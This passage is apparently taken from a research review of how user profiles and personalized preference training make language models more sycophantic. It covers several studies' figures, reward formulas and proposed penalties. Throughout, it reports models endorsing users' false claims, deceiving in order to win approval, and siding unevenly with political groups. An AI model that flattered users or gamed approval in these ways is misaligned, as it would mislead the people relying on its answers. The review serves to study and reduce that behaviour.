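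This reward was also pooled, and the changes that Han and colleagues describe are mostly stylistic. However, the reward model read up to ten turns of conversation before scoring a reply, so it could in principle learn that different kinds of users put hearts on different answers. This is how the 2% of users became a target in the simulated experiment. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom put hearts on them.

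Rewarding models for approval can also change what they say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The models addressed audiences rather than individuals, so they had no single user to agree with. Still, the experiment shows that a reward for being liked may override an instruction to be truthful. Kirk and colleagues also found, using human raters, that preference training amplified the traits people reward, including sycophancy.

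### Grading rubrics that reward support

Many developers replace some human feedback with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree with false claims.

The researchers started with 3,602 values that a language model may express in conversation, such as empathy and supportiveness, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each of the 20 without being told that the study was about sycophancy. Some rubrics nevertheless equated the value with agreement. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric called for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

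For each value, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasized it and once with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and the grader gives each a score r. The training signal for an answer is

advantage = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

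where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a small but regular bonus for agreement can have a large effect. If four answers score 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last has an advantage of about 1.7. If they score 7, 7, 7 and 7.1, the last still has an advantage of about 1.7. So when a group's answers are otherwise equally good, a grader's slight fondness for the agreeable one pushes the model about as hard as a strong preference would.

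After 1,000 training steps, each model answered about 3,300 messages written to tempt it into unwarranted agreement. A separate grader, which had labels for whether each claim was valid, found these average rates of inappropriate agreement:

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the emphasized rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, and longer training might have widened it further.

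The average of 2.95 points comes from comparing opposite rubrics, and the increase over the neutral rubric was only about 2 points. More importantly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected the values because they expected this effect. When they tested 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. They therefore present the result as proof that the mechanism can work, not as an estimate of how much sycophancy automated grading causes in practice.

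The experiment didn't personalize anything, since each rubric applied to all users. A personalized version would turn each user's profile into a rubric, for example by telling the grader that a user values support and dislikes conflict. The same mechanism could then make the model correct that user less often than others. This could happen even if the rubric never mentions agreement, because the grader may score agreement as support.

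Even with the neutral rubric, the model agreed inappropriately 38% of the time, so most of the agreement didn't come from the chosen values. Two recent studies examined whether sycophancy starts earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pre-training and in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate good replies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pre-trained but present in every model with further training, which includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

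These findings weaken the claim that preference training creates sycophancy, but personalized training is still risky, because a personal reward has more sycophancy to amplify if the model is sycophantic before preference training. The starting model's certainty may not offer much protection. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection names an alternative answer, most of the later-stage models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Guo and colleagues had earlier found, however, that models gave way less often on questions they answered consistently.

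### Training on value profiles

The experiments so far counted a changed conclusion as a failure. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead tried to adapt advice to the user's values, so the question is whether their experiment could distinguish useful advice from flattery.

The experiments tested the system on dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as security against independence. Such conflicts are common in real use. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from real conversations, 25% of the requests for personal advice contained one.

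The table shows how closely the values in the answers matched the user's ranking (1 is a perfect match) and how well the reasoning supported the advice (rated from 1 to 5). GPT-4o rated the reasoning in all the answers, and 52 people rated a sample.

| Condition | Match with the user's values | Reasoning, rated by GPT-4o | Reasoning, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
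| Prompt naming the chosen values | 0.37 | 3.81 | 4.04 |
| Trained adapters alone | 0.38 | 3.70 | not rated |
| Adapters and prompt together | 0.52 | 3.41 | 3.88 |

Training alone matched users' values no better than a well-chosen prompt, but combining the two worked better than either. The quality of the reasoning fell as the match improved. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o, the automated grader, partly penalized the values themselves, because it scored answers that stressed personal values such as achievement lower than answers that stressed care for others. That may explain why human raters saw a smaller decline. Their ratings still fell by about 0.2 points, so grader bias probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The human ratings are also noisy, since raters agreed only weakly about the same answers.

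Readers also noticed only a small change in the values. In a second study, 51 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly answers expressed particular values. Personalization raised the ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left other values about the same. This study personalized answers only through the prompt, so it doesn't show how noticeable the trained adapters' effect would be. None of the main measures counted how often the final recommendation changed.

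The experiment also could not have caught the system giving a user a wrong answer to please them, because every dilemma had two defensible sides and the researchers told the grader that scored reasoning to ignore which side an answer took. This design makes sense for studying values, but a perfect score for matching the user's values could come from a thoughtful adviser or from one that always sides with the user.

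The measures also don't capture whether an answer states its premise. "Since security matters most to you, keep the job" and "You should keep the job" could get the same score for expressing security.

The design does make simple flattery less likely, because the system follows a questionnaire rather than the user's approval of its answers, and a person's values can conflict with what they want to hear. For example, someone who ranks security first but has just decided to quit a steady job would probably like to be congratulated, while an answer faithful to their profile would point out the conflict. Testing users like this could help distinguish serving a user's values from sycophancy, especially if some dilemmas also depended on a fact that the user had got wrong.

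### Factual questions asked for different users

The closest thing to a test of how personalized training affects factual answers uses social groups instead of individuals. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) told a 4-billion-parameter model a simulated user's age, gender, education or other characteristics, then asked it questions with objectively correct answers and measured accuracy separately for each group.

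One of their comparison models learned to imitate the best answers from simulated conversations, in which a grader considered both accuracy and the style each group was supposed to prefer. The gap in the table is average accuracy minus accuracy for the worst-served group, in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 47.7% | 39.4% | 6.8 | 12.8 |
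| MMLU-Pro, knowledge across many subjects | 76.7% | 71.1% | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 67.2% | 79.0% | 7.5 | 1.0 |

Training made the model less accurate and less equal across groups in mathematics, but more accurate and much more equal on misconceptions, where sycophancy would be the greater worry. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so its figures are the least certain. Like the personalization tax, the losses in mathematics don't look like sycophancy, because a user's age or gender doesn't imply a belief about the solution to an equation. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same answers without group information, so it can't show how much of any change came from personalization.

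*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did include that kind of comparison. The researchers summarized real users' past conversations as short profiles, then trained two models on the same prompts, one with a reward that used the profile and one with a reward that ignored it. But they compared the two models on how well their answers followed instructions and suited the user. In separate reasoning tests, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the model tested was trained without profiles, so the improvement isn't evidence about the effect of personalization.

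*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also does not test whether personalized training makes a model less truthful. Its TruthfulQA result comes from a model trained on user conversations in general, which scored 36.5%, practically the same as the 36.6% it had scored before. In other runs, a smaller model quickly adapted to individual simulated users, but they differed only in the style and level of expertise they wanted, such as concise or detailed answers, and had no false beliefs for the model to confirm.

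## Evidence from models that read a user's profile when answering

Most chatbots that adapt to their users, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, rely on in-context personalization. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant approach because it is cheap and easy to scale. Most measurements of how personalization affects answers concern this approach, so they show how already trained models use information about a user, but not how personalized training changes a model.

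Even so, these studies come closest to running the swap test at scale, because a profile is easy to swap.

### A profile in front of a doubtful claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often a profile leads a model to leave a doubtful claim unchallenged. They used 3,298 tempting messages like those in their rubric experiment. Each message made one claim and was written for one of 953 invented users. Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions, which differed only in what the model read first. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with when the model read the message alone.

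| What the model read before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile (one paragraph) | +6.97 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with this user or another one, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
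| A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without personalization, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% and averaged about 22%. On average, the profile added roughly one case of inappropriate agreement for every three that occurred without it.

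Another user's profile made little difference, which rules out the idea that any personal-looking paragraph makes a model more likely to agree with false claims. But a matching profile both gives the model information about whom it would be pleasing and can make the user's claim sound better founded. If a user writes that thirty years of gardening have taught her that a certain pesticide is harmless, a profile that mentions the thirty years removes one reason to doubt her. Agreeing is still a failure, because the claim needs correcting, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between agreeing to please her and agreeing because her claim seems more credible.

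Every message already stated the user's claim, so the model didn't learn the user's belief from the profile. In the calculation for personalized rewards, identifying the user made no difference once the question contained the belief, but including a profile in the prompt evidently can.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement about as much for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9 points). The user's manner had a much larger effect. Without any profile, models failed to challenge 34.2% of claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

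The profile had less effect when it was farther from the message. When about 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the two, the profile added 3.87 points over the conversation alone. When a conversation involving the same user separated them instead, the profile added only 1.82 points, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information. A chatbot that places a profile at the top of a long conversation should therefore show less of this effect than one that inserts it beside each new message.

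Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test. It uses synthetic users with complete profiles and messages written to elicit sycophancy, so 6.97 points is not an estimate of the effect on ordinary users with incomplete stored memories.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real chat histories from 38 students at American colleges. Over two weeks, each student asked a chatbot about 90 questions, choosing whatever they would normally ask. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers judge it. Readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the poster was in the wrong.

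By that standard, with no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini in 73%. Adding the raw conversation history raised these rates by 12, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Adding a memory profile that a language model had condensed from the same history raised them by 45, 33 and 16 points.

Both experiments found that a short profile has more effect than the long conversation it was drawn from. In this experiment, though, the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. In support of this, a model's replies were not significantly more sycophantic when it had a more accurate picture of a student's personality.

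Of the other two models, GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with the raw history and showed no significant change with the profile, but it often produced gibberish when given long inputs, and the researchers had to discard 38% of its conversation contexts.

Long conversations containing nothing about the user also increased sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so some of the effect of a user's history may come from its length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that unrelated conversation slightly reduced the failures they counted, but they counted a different kind of failure, and their conversations consisted of technical questions and answers.

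Two models also explained to each student one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's history. The students themselves rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their views. The history alone made no significant difference, but it did when the model could use it to guess the student's politics. When the guess was "very accurate", the explanation was closer to the student's views than when the model had no idea, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points for GPT 4.1 Mini.

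A model can explain a policy that the student favors without making any false claim. The student's profile changes which policy the model explains, and this becomes misleading only if a conservative or a liberal keeps hearing about one side's policies and concludes that no others exist.

### Warmer answers and harder questions

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* is the most direct attempt to separate style from substance. The researchers measured style by emotional validation and tentative wording, and substance by whether the model accepted the user's view of the problem, how much blame it assigned, and whether it kept its position under pressure.

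Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description of the user. Each description was 100–150 words long and combined randomly chosen traits, such as age, income, anxiety and intelligence. GPT-4o Mini then read the two answers and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. The table shows how often it picked the personalized answer, so 50% means the description made no difference.

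| Quality | Personal advice | Moral conflicts from Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More tentative wording | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing more | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Puts more responsibility on the user | Not measured | 50.3% |

In the moral conflicts, the models became gentler without shifting the blame, so they adapted almost only their style. In personal advice, eight of the nine models became gentler and also questioned the user's framing more.

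The advice result, which sounds like the opposite of sycophancy, is poor evidence that the model would correct a false belief more readily, because the measure is loose. The grader counted an answer as challenging the framing if it questioned an assumption or redirected the user to another perspective. One question was how to prevent buyer's remorse after a large purchase, which contains no error to correct. An answer suggesting that the real trouble is the user's anxious temperament would count as a challenge, whether it was good advice or a stereotype about anxious people.

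The researchers also had models defend a position in a debate. When the user replied "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalized answer was the more "open" one in 72.6% of pairs. From this and from longer debates, they conclude that personalization makes a model yield more when it acts as a peer. But the grader judged openness by questions, acknowledgments and words such as "might" and "perhaps", so a model could score as more open without conceding anything. The grader had used largely the same cues to judge tentative wording.

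The ten-round debates provide a better measure because the grader checked whether the model had ended up arguing the opposite side. They tested only one model, Qwen3 235B. Telling the model who its opponent was made no significant difference, but its odds of switching sides were about 2.4 times as high when objections drew on personal experience as when they were generic. In a companion test, where users with a long-term goal pressed for an easier option, personal objections made the odds of giving in about 4.6 times as high. The personal objections contained different arguments from the generic ones, including first-hand stories and appeals to what was at stake for the speaker, so the model may have been responding to more persuasive rhetoric.

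The evidence on tone is firmer. For Qwen3 235B, replies were no more or less open when the model was given an equally long description of Washington, D.C. instead of a user description. A sentence or two of demographic facts had nearly the same effect as a full user description. Users whose descriptions suggested that they liked validation also received more open replies. The model apparently inferred what the user wanted from very little information and adjusted its tone to match.

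When the user named a wrong option on the multiple-choice law and philosophy questions, accuracy fell by an average of 14 to 15 percentage points if the model had no description of the user and 15 to 16 points if it had one.

### Factual errors, and what the headline percentages count

Personal information can also cause factual errors unrelated to agreeing with the user. Sun and colleagues attribute an error to personalization when a model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. Their benchmark pairs each of 500 users with one factual question. Three models, each personalized in four ways, answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the test questions correctly. Canceling the history's influence inside the model raised accuracy to 75% or more in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, so the models were mostly able to answer the questions.

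These very poor scores reflect a test designed to induce mistakes. The researchers chose questions that resembled a user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. In most cases the prompt then told the model to answer from the chat history, so a model that followed the instruction could hardly avoid mistakes. The mistakes also don't necessarily match the user's beliefs, because a model can carry a detail from an old conversation into its answer even when the user has no view on the question.

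Sun and colleagues then had small models learn facts by questioning larger teacher models. The small models' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had read a user's history. However, the ordinary teacher was told to be factual and explain each step in detail, while the personalized teacher was told to answer concisely from the history. Some of the loss may come from the shorter explanations.

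Profiles do much less damage on ordinary test questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rephrased questions from three standard benchmarks as a user might ask them and added a profile. Accuracy fell by at most 4.3%.

The same researchers report that personalization caused an average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% on three different measures across 13 models. Each figure is the number of points by which scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, when models answered with a profile and retrieved memories instead of no personal context. The figures are not percentages of answers that got worse.

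- The 45.9-point drop concerns irrelevant personal references. Asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct definition and then told a retired police officer that GDP was like the crime statistics for a city. This is clumsy, but the content is unchanged.
- The 41.7-point drop concerns omissions. Without personal context, answers to open-ended requests for advice included 81% of the options that would have been useful to that user. With it, they included 40%. Which options went missing varied with the user's gender, age and physical health.
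- The 61.7-point drop concerns sycophancy. A grader scored how far an answer had drifted from a general answer towards the user's preferences. The average score, where 100 means no drift, was 87 without context, 67 with memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both.

The omissions could matter as much as the sycophancy, because users can't notice options that the model leaves out. The sycophancy score is harder to interpret, since shifting an answer towards the user's preference may be what they need when choosing a holiday but a serious fault when they are weighing evidence.

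Wang and colleagues also took profiles that favored one side of an issue, reversed the preference and asked again. In 94.8% of cases, the answer moved to the opposite side. This is strong evidence that the direction of the answer came from the user's stated preference. The researchers expected neutrality on these questions, so the result doesn't show that models would reverse a factual answer as readily.

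*OP-Bench* comes closer to testing facts. It includes 100 questions that contain a factual error connected with the user's profile and invite the model to go along with it. On a scale where 100 means full resistance, GPT-4o Mini scored 81 on these questions without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 89 to between 56 and 62. Scores for resisting the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell by similar amounts. Across the whole benchmark, memory systems lowered a model's score by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without memory, but that score combines several problems, and over half of the 1,700 questions test whether a chatbot keeps repeating itself.

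The benchmark's creators looked for a cause by measuring the models' attention. Memory systems retrieved notes about the user even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. Attention is only a rough guide to what shapes an answer, but the finding is consistent with the errors Sun and colleagues describe.

### Political questions put to six systems

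In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) randomly assigned political views to scripted users in 7,500 ordinary-looking conversations. Each user chatted for seven turns, revealing a view, and then asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" The user pressed twice for a straight answer but never asked for one from a particular side. Two language models scored the answers, and Timoneda counted declining to take a position as a separate outcome.

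On abortion, a score of 0 means it should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases. As a control with nothing at stake, the audit also asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Users either disliked it, had no strong view, or liked it. The last column shows how far a system's answer moved, on another ten-point scale, with each step from dislike to no strong view to like.

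| System | Declined to take a position on abortion | Average positions across types of user, when it took one | Movement on pizza per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | 3.8 |

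GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. This appears to break OpenAI's rule that its models be neutral by default. DeepSeek's answers shifted much more, from supporting near-total prohibition to supporting broad legality, but it took a position in only about a quarter of them.

Claude mostly took no position, as Anthropic intends. But it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with 3% for everyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and some conservative. A swap test that compares only the positions a model takes would miss this unequal treatment, because the users differ in how often they get a position at all.

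Systems that declined the direct question also weren't always neutral earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the systems' replies while the user was still explaining their view. Gemma, which refused every direct question about abortion, had leaned towards the views of strongly liberal users in three of its four earlier replies. Claude had stayed in the middle until the last of these replies, when it leaned towards the views of strongly conservative users but still argued for exceptions such as rape.

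All six systems sided with the user about pizza, so their restraint on abortion does not come from an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, where the questions had settled answers, five of the six kept the same position for every user. Grok was the exception, and it accommodated climate sceptics the most. It also extended this accommodation to gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned before.

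Different versions of the same product accommodated different political groups. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated liberal users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. No system treated all contested subjects the same way. For example, DeepSeek mostly declined to discuss its view of abortion but readily took the user's side on Catalan independence.

The figures for systems that rarely took a position are less reliable because the few answers they gave may not be typical. Timoneda's statistical checks supported most of the shifts towards users, but not Claude's shift on abortion. The audit tested the commercial models through their programming interfaces, so it provides little evidence about the effect of any extra instructions in the consumer apps.

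### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies used stories from the same Reddit forum and reached different conclusions. The nine-model study found no change in how much responsibility models assigned to the user. The study of 38 students found increases in sycophancy of up to 45 points. Wang and colleagues report that, without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash affirmed the user in 67.5% of cases where the user was clearly at fault, and that a profile raised this rate by 19.5%.

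The profiles are more likely to be the main reason than the scoring method, because picking the more blaming of two answers should detect even a slight softening. The nine-model study rewrote the stories in neutral language, then added a random personality sketch with no instruction to use it. The students' memory profiles came from their own conversations and were accompanied by a prompt to personalize, and each story ended with some version of "Was I wrong?"

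A similar difference may explain the conflicting results on facts, since personal information seems to increase agreement mainly when it relates to the claim. Random sketches barely affected agreement with wrong answers about law and philosophy, but memory sharply lowered resistance to false claims in *OP-Bench*, where the claims were based on the user's profile. The contrast between matching and mismatched profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment also suggests that relevance matters.

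Wang and colleagues found evidence against treating this as a general rule. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tested each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles had the same effect, and only 5.5% of the questions depended on a few particular profiles.

Results also depend on how a test defines pleasing the user. Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in the experiment with doubtful claims, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that moved furthest towards the user in Wang and colleagues' test, dropping from 49 to 1 with a profile. These are different models from the same generation, and the two tests measure different things. A model can lean towards a user's preferences on an open question and still correct a false statement, much as the audited systems sided with users on pizza but mostly kept to their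 answers on climate change.

Newer models may be improving, but the evidence is mixed. GPT 5.1 resisted the memory profiles that swayed GPT 4.1 Mini. However, the later GPT-5.4's score on Wang and colleagues' test fell from 76 to 10 when the model read a profile.

### What would carry over to personalized training

All six systems in Timoneda's audit could place users correctly on a political scale after a few turns of small talk. Training could therefore teach a model to recognize believers and sceptics from such cues alone and treat them differently, as it did with the gullible simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

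If a user's profile makes a model agree more often before preference training, the training would also have a larger effect. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, the effect of light training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the false belief. If a profile raises p from 2% to 9%, p(1 − p) rises from about 0.02 to 0.08, and the same small reward for agreement changes the model about four times as much. This applies directly to methods such as P-RLHF, which can put a user's profile in the prompt during training.

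The effect sizes measured with profiles would not carry over to personalized preference training. A profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, but none of those models had learned from the choices of the user in the profile. A reward fitted to a person who prefers being corrected could reduce such agreement. The weakening over long conversations may not apply either, because text in a prompt can lose influence as more text follows it, whereas weights trained for one user affect every reply.

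The audited systems took the user's side on pizza but mostly declined to do so on abortion, which suggests that developers' training and rules hold back a tendency to side with the user. Whether that restraint would survive personalized training is the least certain point. Unlike a profile in the prompt, further training on one user's choices changes the weights behind the restraint. If that user rewards agreement about food and films, the model might learn to agree about abortion and the climate as well.

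## Training and testing methods meant to adapt to users without changing conclusions

Developers who want a model to learn a user's tastes but not the user's mistakes can change the preference data, the reward, the optimization, or how the finished model answers. Researchers have proposed methods for each, but have tested few on models trained for individual users. Most of the methods require someone to know which claims are true, or at least which questions have a true answer.

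### Reweighting and relabeling choices

After auditing three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommended checking how raters treat each type of claim and reweighting the data before training. Each recorded choice would get a weight in the training loss, and that weight would be below 1 for types of claim where raters rewarded unwarranted agreement. They also suggested recruiting more representative raters. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so their work does not show how much either step would help.

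Reweighting suits pooled data better than personal data. In a pooled dataset with thousands of false claims, some raters will have preferred the correction, and a developer can give their choices more weight. One user's record might contain only three false claims, and the user may have chosen the agreeable answer each time. The developer can reduce the influence of those choices, but the record would still contain no examples of the user preferring a correction.

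Relabeling preference data can help keep a model from learning to give false answers that users prefer. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in Chatbot Arena, where voters had often preferred toxic content to a refusal, and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. They tested this only on harmful content and with pooled training, but a developer could treat false claims the same way. In the earlier calculation, an invented user who wrongly believes in a supplement picks the false answer 62% of the time. Reversing a fifth of those picks would bring the two answers level, and reversing half would put the true answer about 0.8 points ahead.

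The developer would then be training a "personal" model on choices the user did not make, and should probably disclose this. The method also needs reliable labels. If a grader wrongly marks a claim as false, relabeling teaches the model to contradict a user who is right. When experts disagree about a claim, there is no correct label to substitute.

### A shared reward beside the personal one

A developer can instead leave the user's choices unchanged and add an accuracy reward that is the same for everyone, r(x, y, u) = c(x, y) + s(x, y, u). *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an idea of how this works in practice. Its grading rubric deducts 3 to 4 points for a factual error, such as recommending a product that doesn't exist, and 1 to 2 points for a suspected one. It scores personalization separately, from −5 for adding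 too many irrelevant personal details to 5 for details that greatly improve the answer.

If a developer simply added the scores for accuracy and personalization, good personalization could outweigh a factual error. A false answer that loses 3 points for the error and gains 5 for personalization would beat an accurate answer that gains only 1.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies users who have different goals but a common interest in safety. Applied to single answers, its condition is that the shared penalty for false answers must exceed 2M, where M is the largest absolute value the personal reward can take. Two answers can differ by at most 2M in personal reward, so a larger penalty ranks every true answer above every false one for every user, provided the answers are otherwise equal. The personal reward therefore needs a cap, because a user who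 always chooses agreement otherwise implies an unlimited reward for it. Ranking true answers first makes the model more likely to give them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Lin and Brown's experiments suggest that the shared term should be learned from its own data. In six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without breaking a speed limit, they compared a safety reward learned from separate safety judgments with one learned from users' mixed preferences. Task performance was 1.04 with separate judgments and 0.82 with mixed preferences, on a scale where 1 is the performance of a system that knew the true safety rule. Safety violations were 1% and 5%, respectively, of the number committed by a system that ignored safety. The reward learned from mixed preferences included users' personal goals as well as the common safety rule, and results got worse when one type of user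 supplied ten times as much data as the others.

Lin and Brown's solution learns a set of behaviors that users prefer and lets the system choose only among those, rather than adding rewards. In a small language test with one question and three categories of answer, this eliminated harmful choices but lowered the task score from 0.95 to 0.75.

The method works because all the users want safety. But people with a false belief do not all prefer the true answer, so an accuracy term learned from their choices could reproduce their error. Fact-checkers would have to supply the labels for c.

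### Personalizing only named features

A stricter design lets the personal reward depend only on features that a developer has listed, such as length, bullet points and reading level:

s(x, y, u) = w₁(u) f₁(y) + w₂(u) f₂(y) + …

Movva and colleagues built something close to style-only personalization. They gave each Community Alignment annotator personal weights on a set of subjective features, which improved predictions of the annotators' choices. But those features included content on which annotators differed, such as sustainability, as well as style. A developer who wanted to personalize only style would have to drop the content features and accept less accurate predictions.

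A feature's label can also mislead readers. The labels GPT-4 gave Shenfeld and colleagues' features describe only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers it was shown, so a feature labeled "informal" may also slightly reward agreement. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) argues that features extracted separately from the reward, as in Movva and colleagues' method, may not be the ones that drive preferences. It adds that such methods usually keep each feature's weight the same for every question, although someone may want short answers about recipes and long ones about medicine.

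Even a preference about length, which a simple word count can measure, can change a model's conclusions. Suppose a user wants brief answers, so the reward falls by 1 point for every 100 words, and correcting a misconception takes 100 words more than endorsing it. The correction then scores 1 point lower, and training at β = 1 makes the model less accurate by dividing the odds of the correction over the endorsement by about 2.7.

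### A penalty for unwarranted agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the optimization so that it cannot make a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. For each prompt that conveys a false belief, they require

average A under the new model ≤ average A under the starting model

where A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Of all the models that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

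r(x, y) − λ(x) A(x, y)

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)}

As before, m₁ is the starting model's average of e^(βr) among endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones.

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of every endorsing answer multiplies those odds by e^(−βλ). The two factors cancel when e^(βλ) = m₁/m₀, which gives the formula for λ. If ordinary training would reduce agreement, m₁ is smaller than m₀, so λ is zero and the rewards stay the same.

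The penalty is attractive for personalization because it doesn't affect how the model ranks corrections. It lowers all endorsing answers by the same amount, so a user who likes warmth would still get a warm correction.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If endorsing answers score half a point more than corrections, λ is 0.5, and a model that endorsed the belief half the time before training still does so afterward. For the mistaken supplement user, the penalty raises the chance of a true answer from 38% to 50% at β = 1, compared with 81% under pooled training. Matching that would take a penalty of about 2 points.

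Another limitation is that the penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so it doesn't cover questions like "Does this supplement relieve joint pain?" In a personalized model, a user's false belief may be present only in the user embedding, where a detector that reads the conversation won't find it.

Penalizing all agreement would remove the need to know which beliefs are false, but it would also penalize agreement with users who are right. In the same example, users with correct beliefs get the true answer 92% of the time under personalized training at β = 1. A penalty of 0.5 points lowers that to 88%, and a penalty of 2 points lowers it to 62%.

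Computing λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts. This version guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average, so agreement could still rise for some users and fall for others. Both versions need a detector for A, such as a language model acting as judge or a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. They warn that detectors work poorly on beliefs implied by selective framing, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection, but their own correction remains theoretical.

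The same algebra suggests a variant that needs no truth labels. A developer could start from the pooled model, sort its answers to a question by verdict, and subtract from the personal reward of each verdict's answers

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βs) among answers with that verdict)

Personal training would then keep each verdict exactly as common as in the pooled model and change only which answer the model gives among those with the same verdict. This idea is extrapolated from Theorem 6, and Shapira and colleagues do not propose or test it. It would preserve the pooled model's mistakes and block changes in advice that a user's circumstances justify.

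### Removing the user's influence while the model answers

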